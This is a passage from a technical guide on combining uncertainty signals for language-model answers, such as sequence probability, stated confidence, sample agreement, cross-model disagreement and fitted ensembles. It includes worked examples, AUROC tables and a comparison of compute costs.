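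A second model can therefore catch many repeated errors, especially if it is stronger. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's hidden states, the average AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used only the text of answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model's own samples agreed, they found that models disagreed with each other more on wrong answers than on right ones. Mixing programs from two models also exposed repeated errors in code. A second model's disagreement is a useful warning, but its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than an independent check would be.

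## What is gained by combining signals, and what does it cost?

A second model isn't always available, but a system can often compute several signals from one model. Averaging two signals improves the ranking if each ranks answers better than chance and the two make different mistakes. Here are six answers with their places in two rankings:

| Answer | Correct? | Place by sequence probability | Place by stated confidence | Average place |
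|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | Yes | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| D | No | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| E | No | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| F | No | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Sequence probability wrongly ranks D above C, and stated confidence wrongly ranks E above B. Each signal orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89. Ranking the answers by their average place across the two signals orders all nine pairs correctly. If both signals had ranked D above C, the average would have done so too.

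A simple model shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose $K$ equally good signals each have an AUROC of $A$, and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two signals among answers with the same correctness label. The AUROC of their average is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(A)\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}}\right)$$

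where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two signals with AUROCs of 0.75 reach 0.83 together if they are uncorrelated, 0.78 if $r$ is 0.5, and only 0.76 if $r$ is 0.9. Averaging can also do harm. Under the same assumptions, giving equal weight to a signal at 0.75 and an unrelated one at chance lowers the AUROC to 0.68.

### Ways to combine two scores

| Method | Labelled answers needed | Other requirements |
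|---|---|---|
| Plain or weighted average | None, if the weights are fixed in advance | Scores on comparable scales |
| Average of ranks | None | A batch of answers to rank |
| Product | None | Scores that are never negative |
| Fitted model | About 100 or more | Labels from a similar task |

If one score varies much more than the other, a plain average mostly follows that score. For example, the logarithm of a sequence probability may run from 0 to −40, while agreement runs from 0 to 1. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) found that averaging raw scores didn't work, but that even a simple average helped after rescaling. Averaging ranks also solves the scale problem, but it discards the size of the gaps between scores. A system that receives one question at a time would also need a stored batch to rank each answer against.

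### Multiplying confidence by consistency

A product avoids the scale problem because multiplying either score by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply an answer's uncertainty according to its token probabilities by its average dissimilarity to $M$ other samples:

$$U(y)=-\log P(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-g(y,y_i)\bigr)$$

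Here $g$ is the similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model words a correct answer unusually, with a probability of 0.05, but its other samples mean nearly the same, so the average dissimilarity is 0.05. Multiplying the negative log probability by the dissimilarity gives an uncertainty score of 0.15. An invented name with a probability of 0.4 and a dissimilarity of 0.7 gets 0.64. Sequence probability alone would have ranked the invented name as more likely to be correct.

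Vashurin and colleagues tested three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answers, multiplying the sequence probability score by dissimilarity raised its prediction rejection ratio from 0.409 to 0.451 on question answering, from 0.399 to 0.519 on translation and from 0.328 to 0.378 on summaries. Some version of the product had the best score for every model and type of task. Adding the two terms worked less well, possibly in part because the sum doesn't rescale them.

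Hobelsberger and colleagues tested the product independently on Llama 3.2 3B, with ten extra samples per question. These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Sequence probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| Questions on a passage | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| Trivia | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.838 | 0.786 |

The first three differences are within the noise, and on mathematics the product did worse. One likely reason is that entailment classifiers are bad at telling whether two numbers match. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a generic similarity measure can miss small deviations that change a mathematical result. Hobelsberger and colleagues credit the product with improving both calibration and ranking, but in their results the clearest gains are in calibration, on three of the four tasks. For high-risk uses, they suggest taking the larger of the two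 uncertainties, so that high uncertainty from either one is enough to withhold an answer.

### Agreement and self-assessment

An early combination for models that don't reveal token probabilities comes from Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*. The model answers once at a temperature of 0, then five more times with a prompt that asks for a chain of thought. The agreement score $O$ compares the first answer with the other five, mainly by whether a classifier thinks they contradict each other. Two follow-up questions then ask whether the answer is correct, with 1 point for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". The average is $S$, and the final confidence is

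$$C=0.7\,O+0.3\,S$$

An answer that all the samples repeat but the model twice labels incorrect scores 0.70, which is lower than the 0.755 for an answer with weaker agreement (0.65) that the model twice labels correct. Self-assessment can therefore lower the ranking of a repeated error, if the model labels it incorrect when asked.

The AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo were high for 2023. The last column comes from an ablation that removed the chain of thought from the extra samples.

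| Task | Plain sampling | Self-assessment | Combination | Combination, no chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.837 |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 0.882 |
| Common sense | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| Trivia | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 0.792 |

On GSM8K, the combination lost nearly all its advantage over self-assessment without the chain of thought. GPT-3.5's first answers there were right only 47% of the time, so comparing them with worked solutions checks guesses against a better method. That is useful, but part of the gain comes from the better method rather than from combining two signals. On trivia, where reasoning matters less, the combination kept most of its advantage without the chain of thought.

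### Fitting the weights to labelled answers

Instead of choosing weights in advance, a researcher can fit them to answers already marked right or wrong. Logistic regression is the usual choice. For signals $s_1,\dots,s_m$ it estimates

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1s_1+\dots+w_ms_m)}}$$

The fit can give a useless signal a weight near zero and a misleading one a negative weight, so not every signal has to rank answers well by itself.

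*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested four ways of combining signals, namely logistic regression, a tuned weighted average and two methods based on decision trees. Four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families answered short questions, wrote programs and wrote long factual texts. The best combination beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, though often only slightly. On code, the gains were one or two points (for example, 0.88 against 0.86 for GPT-4o), similar to the gain from using the mix of tests, plans and token entropy instead of self-written tests alone.

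The study picks the best single signal by its test results, which favours the single signal, as Chauhan and colleagues point out, but reporting the best of four combination methods also favours the combination. Logistic regression offered the best balance of ranking and stability, but it usually needed 200 to 300 labelled answers to settle, while the weighted average often needed 100 to 200.

Combining only the signals that compare samples worked nearly as well as combining all the signals. Combining only token-probability scores from a single answer helped little, presumably because they are all computed from the same probabilities and are wrong about many of the same answers.

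Combining signals can still help when the labels come from a different but similar task. Chauhan and colleagues fitted the weights on one dataset and applied them to a companion, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The combination beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 settings, and in 13 it did no worse than with labels from the same dataset. But the paired datasets were similar, and the study didn't test weights fitted on trivia on a task like code. Fitted weights can transfer badly, as they did for Xi and colleagues' classifier of visible clues, and Althoubi found that even turning reasoning on can reverse a weight's sign. Someone without labels from a similar task is probably safer with a fixed average.

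### Token certainty and reasoning consistency in fact-checking

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals for models that judge whether a claim is true. The first, certainty, is usually the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". For the second, consistency, the model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false, and a classifier estimates how often the two sets contradict each other. Consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction.

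Suppose the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the capital is Canberra should mention Canberra whether it is told to assume the claim is true or false, so its explanations agree. However, a model that argues for whichever side it is given will look inconsistent even if it has learned the right answer.

The method combines the certainty and consistency scores using their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. For a certainty of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.33, while the plain average is 0.55.

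Across five models and three sets of claims, the combined score had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in every case but one. Stated confidence did better with GPT-4o on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. That test had only 187 claims, so the exception may be noise, but some of the combined score's wins may also be noise.

The evidence that both parts are needed is weaker. The paper states that the combination had the lowest calibration error in nearly all settings, but its table shows this in only five of 15. Consistency alone was better calibrated than the combination in nine. These figures measure calibration, so they don't show which score ranks claims best.

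Keeping the two scores separate also helps identify the source of the doubt, which can't be identified from a single combined score. When certainty was high but consistency was low, Wang and colleagues had the system search the web for the point on which the explanations disagreed. This gave an F1 score of 0.66 on SciFact, compared with 0.58 for a broader search.

### Comparing a direct answer with one built from parts

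Sampling repeats the same question. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, ask it in two different ways. The name comes from operads, a mathematical language for plugging small operations into larger ones. The method takes three steps:

1. Ask the full question: "Who is the female star in Gone with the Wind married to?"
2. Ask the first part: "Who is the female star in Gone with the Wind?"
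3. Put that answer into the second part, "Who is Vivien Leigh married to?", and compare the result with the direct answer.

In one example, the expected answer was Laurence Olivier, an actress's husband, but a reasoning model asked the full question named Clark Gable, her co-star. When it answered the question in parts, it named her two husbands, including Olivier. The mismatch correctly flagged the direct answer as wrong. Comparing the two answers can also raise a false alarm. Asked which mythology a Greek sculptor's birthplace belongs to, a model correctly answered Greek mythology. When the question was split, the second part asked only what the city was "a part of", and the model named a region.

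Bottman and colleagues used logistic regression to combine this check with agreement among three chain-of-thought samples, fitting the weights on other models' labelled answers. The table shows how much the combination's AUROC exceeded that of agreement alone:

| Dataset | Twelve instruction-tuned models | Five reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +0.092 | not tested |
| MuSiQue | +0.153 | +0.052 |
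| StrategyQA | +0.164 | +0.050 |
| DROP | +0.117 | +0.071 |
| GSM8K | not tested | +0.134 |

All these gains are larger than the noise. The check and agreement correlated at only 0.39 in the reasoning models, so they often made different mistakes. With ten samples instead of three, the reasoning models' gains shrank to between 0.012 and 0.054, and two of the four gains could be noise.

The paper calls the three-sample comparison "equal-cost" because the check and the samples each take three calls. The combination needs both, so it takes six. For the instruction-tuned models, the extra calls add little compute, since the check's answers are limited to 64 tokens and the chain-of-thought samples to 512. For the reasoning models, the combination uses about twice as much compute as the three samples alone, so a fair comparison would be with agreement among six samples.

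The large gains for instruction-tuned models may also have a simpler cause. Only the new check used the graded answer, which was the direct one. The agreement score measured only how well the chain-of-thought samples matched each other. Counting how many samples matched the direct answer might have achieved part of the gain. Those models also received sub-questions written by people, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. For the reasoning models, another model extracted the sub-questions from the chain of thought.

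### The cost of each answer

| Signal | Full-length generations | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 1 | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | 1 | A few tokens |
| P(True) | 1 | One short call that rereads the question and answer |
| Agreement among $K$ samples | $K$ | Grouping |
| Product with $M$ other samples | $1+M$ | $M$ comparisons |
| Agreement and self-assessment | 6 | Two follow-up questions, plus comparisons |

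Grouping answers takes almost no computation when a program can match numbers or letters. If ten answers all differ, grouping them by entailment takes 90 classifier runs, because each of the 45 pairs is checked in both directions. The classifier is small, so these runs still take little computation compared with generating the ten answers, but using a large model to compare them takes more. Generating the answers in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation.

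Having the model state its confidence as a number takes a few extra tokens, which can noticeably lengthen the output when the answer is only a label. After 4,000 tokens of reasoning, ten extra tokens add only 0.25% to the length.

### A second sample or a second signal?

Suppose the publisher's model uses 4,000 tokens for each of 10,000 answers, or 40 million in total. Adding a stated confidence score to every answer would add about 0.1 million tokens, while sampling every answer a second time would add another 40 million.

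The bell-curve formula shows why the second sample may also improve AUROC less than a different kind of signal would. Suppose one signal has an AUROC of 0.75, and its values in repeated samples have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging it over two samples raises the AUROC to 0.76, and averaging over unlimited samples raises it to 0.77. Combining it with an equally good signal of another kind, with a correlation of 0.4 between the two, gives 0.79 from a single sample.

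Measuring agreement requires at least two samples, which complicates the choice between adding signals and adding samples. In the mathematics tasks of *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combining stated confidence and agreement over two samples worked better than using either signal alone over eight. Averaging stated confidence over a second sample raised the AUROC by only 0.021, while also counting whether the two answers matched added another 0.108 without further sampling. Going from two samples to five with both signals added just 0.026 more and took two and a half times the computation.

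Wang and Stengel-Eskin's distractor method gives similar evidence for calibration. Combining five distractors with five samples takes 32% more compute than their standard agreement baseline. Agreement among 100 samples takes 7.6 times as much compute as the combination and was still worse calibrated.

For a reasoning model, the publisher should first ask the model to state its confidence as a number and, if the budget allows a second sample, also check whether the two answers agree. For short factual answers, the publisher may not need extra samples if token probabilities are available, since ten extra samples barely improved on sequence probability in the test by Hobelsberger and colleagues.

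The publisher could also draw a second sample only for the third of answers with the lowest first scores, which would reduce the extra tokens from 40 million to about 13 million. But a confident error in the other two thirds would never be checked against a second sample. Chen and Mueller leave this kind of adaptive sampling as an open question.
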